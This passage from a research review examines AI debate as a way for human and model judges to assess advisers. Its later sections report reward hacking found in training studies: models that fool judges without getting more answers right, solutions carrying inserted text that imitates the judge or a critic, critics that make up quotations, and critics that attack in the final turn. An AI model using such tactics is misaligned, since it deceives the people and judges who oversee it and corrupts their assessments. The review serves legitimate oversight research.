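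Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was the same in every version of a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so part of the 22-point difference could come from two of the stories being easier. Reversing the order within each story would show whether order itself had an effect. Khan and colleagues did something similar with their model judges by running every debate twice with the advisers' positions swapped.

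### Judges who already have an opinion

Almost all judges of the hidden stories began near even odds. Real judges often have an opinion before they hear any argument, and they may assess the evidence by whether it fits that opinion.

Rahman and colleagues studied AI debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), with both people and language models as judges. They separated judges with mainstream beliefs from sceptical ones to see whether debate helped both groups. They concluded that, overall, debate helps judges assess controversial claims.

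Carro, Mester and colleagues used a similar division in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who believes such aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false statement that the policy dealt only with exploratory research. About half the judges in each group began with a false general belief of this kind.

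Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Neither had a document hidden from the judge, so the experiment tests whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, not whether a judge can assess claims about an unread source.

The study collected 507 human judgments across five procedures. In the main debate group, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

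Those results are weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy than they appear. The debate group started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve. It finished 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups this small. Even after a debate, more than 40% of the judges were wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to related questions. Some judges read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about another aspect, such as what kind of supersonic flight ended in an accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

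Groups did best when their members voted without talking. The accuracy of their combined verdicts, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, small groups read the debate and then discussed it, which hardly changed their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). The discussion brought in no new evidence, so the judges had little to learn from it.

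### Biases of model judges

People who use AI advisers may also want an AI judge, which is cheaper than a human and can read any number of debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time when judging debates but only 54% when judging consultancies, barely better than chance.

The model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. They sometimes reversed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, in some cases with over 98% confidence both times. Human judges showed little bias towards either position when they read a debate, and they tended to be underconfident. The model judges' biases may partly explain why they did better when advisers could use only quotations.

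Results were also mixed for newer judges in Carro and colleagues' study. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate could help them less than it could help people.

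The researchers then instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement less often after a debate (8.1% of the time) than before it (13.1%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to hold a belief may not work like a belief that a person has formed over years, and some models may simply have followed the instruction more rigidly than others.

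Panels of models tended to follow the majority. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the group had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one. Panels of different models did not show this pattern, and those with seven members became more accurate during discussion. A judge who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask a different model before showing it the first verdict.

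Elasky and colleagues suggest a reason why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their experiments, one model answered a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and the answer. The judge's verdicts were better with debate than with consultancy for three of five pairs of models, and about the same for the other two.

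In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge. Once those judges had a critique to read, they checked the answer much less often and treated the critic's view as testimony. A judge of the ship's file would make the same mistake by accepting the opponent's claim that the survey was inadequate without looking at the invoice.

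Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of reply made no measurable difference. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The judge in these experiments had all the evidence from the start. When the source is hidden, a reply may matter more because it can reveal a passage the judge has not seen.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic as well as hidden articles, and also got less consistent results without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues summarise the work as showing that debate did not reliably beat asking the judge model for the answer when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Much of debate's advantage in the hidden-story experiments may therefore come from showing the judge useful passages.

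### Training advisers to win

Most of the advisers so far were people, or models that had not been specially trained to persuade the judge. When developers reward a model for every answer that a judge accepts, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics using a judge model's verdicts and no answer key. The share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A stricter judge, which had wrongly accepted far fewer answers before training, was harder to exploit.

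An opponent can limit how much a judge is misled. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model related to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge assessed the model's solutions without help. In the other, the same model also acted as a critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them for training in either version.

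Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model learned to insert text into its solutions that looked as if the judge or a critic had written it. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

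The highest accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but accuracy with a critic also did not collapse as training continued, which is more useful. When nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train too long.

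This success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers then limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. A judge of human or AI advisers faces the same trade-off when setting the length of a reply.

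Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that solutions in mathematics debates became more accurate with training, but the critic also learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh and emotional language, and a weak judge increasingly believed it. In debates with four turns, the critic would agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer answer. Each version was trained only once, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often.

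To prevent such final-turn attacks, Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the other side can show that an objection is spurious.

It is unclear how much of debate's value depends on training the critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* by generating many arguments and choosing those most likely to win. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critiques improved accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic added little. But in their own preliminary trials, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

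Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious errors. But this critic was rewarded more when the judge rejected a solution, so it stopped confirming correct ones and learned to nitpick in the same way as a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth worked, but slowly, even though the model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

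The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it could see the solution. Letting the other side reply made the judge more reliable, but the replies also became aggressive, with bold text, capital letters and accusations. A quotation tool would have caught the invented quotations before the judge had to decide whom to believe.
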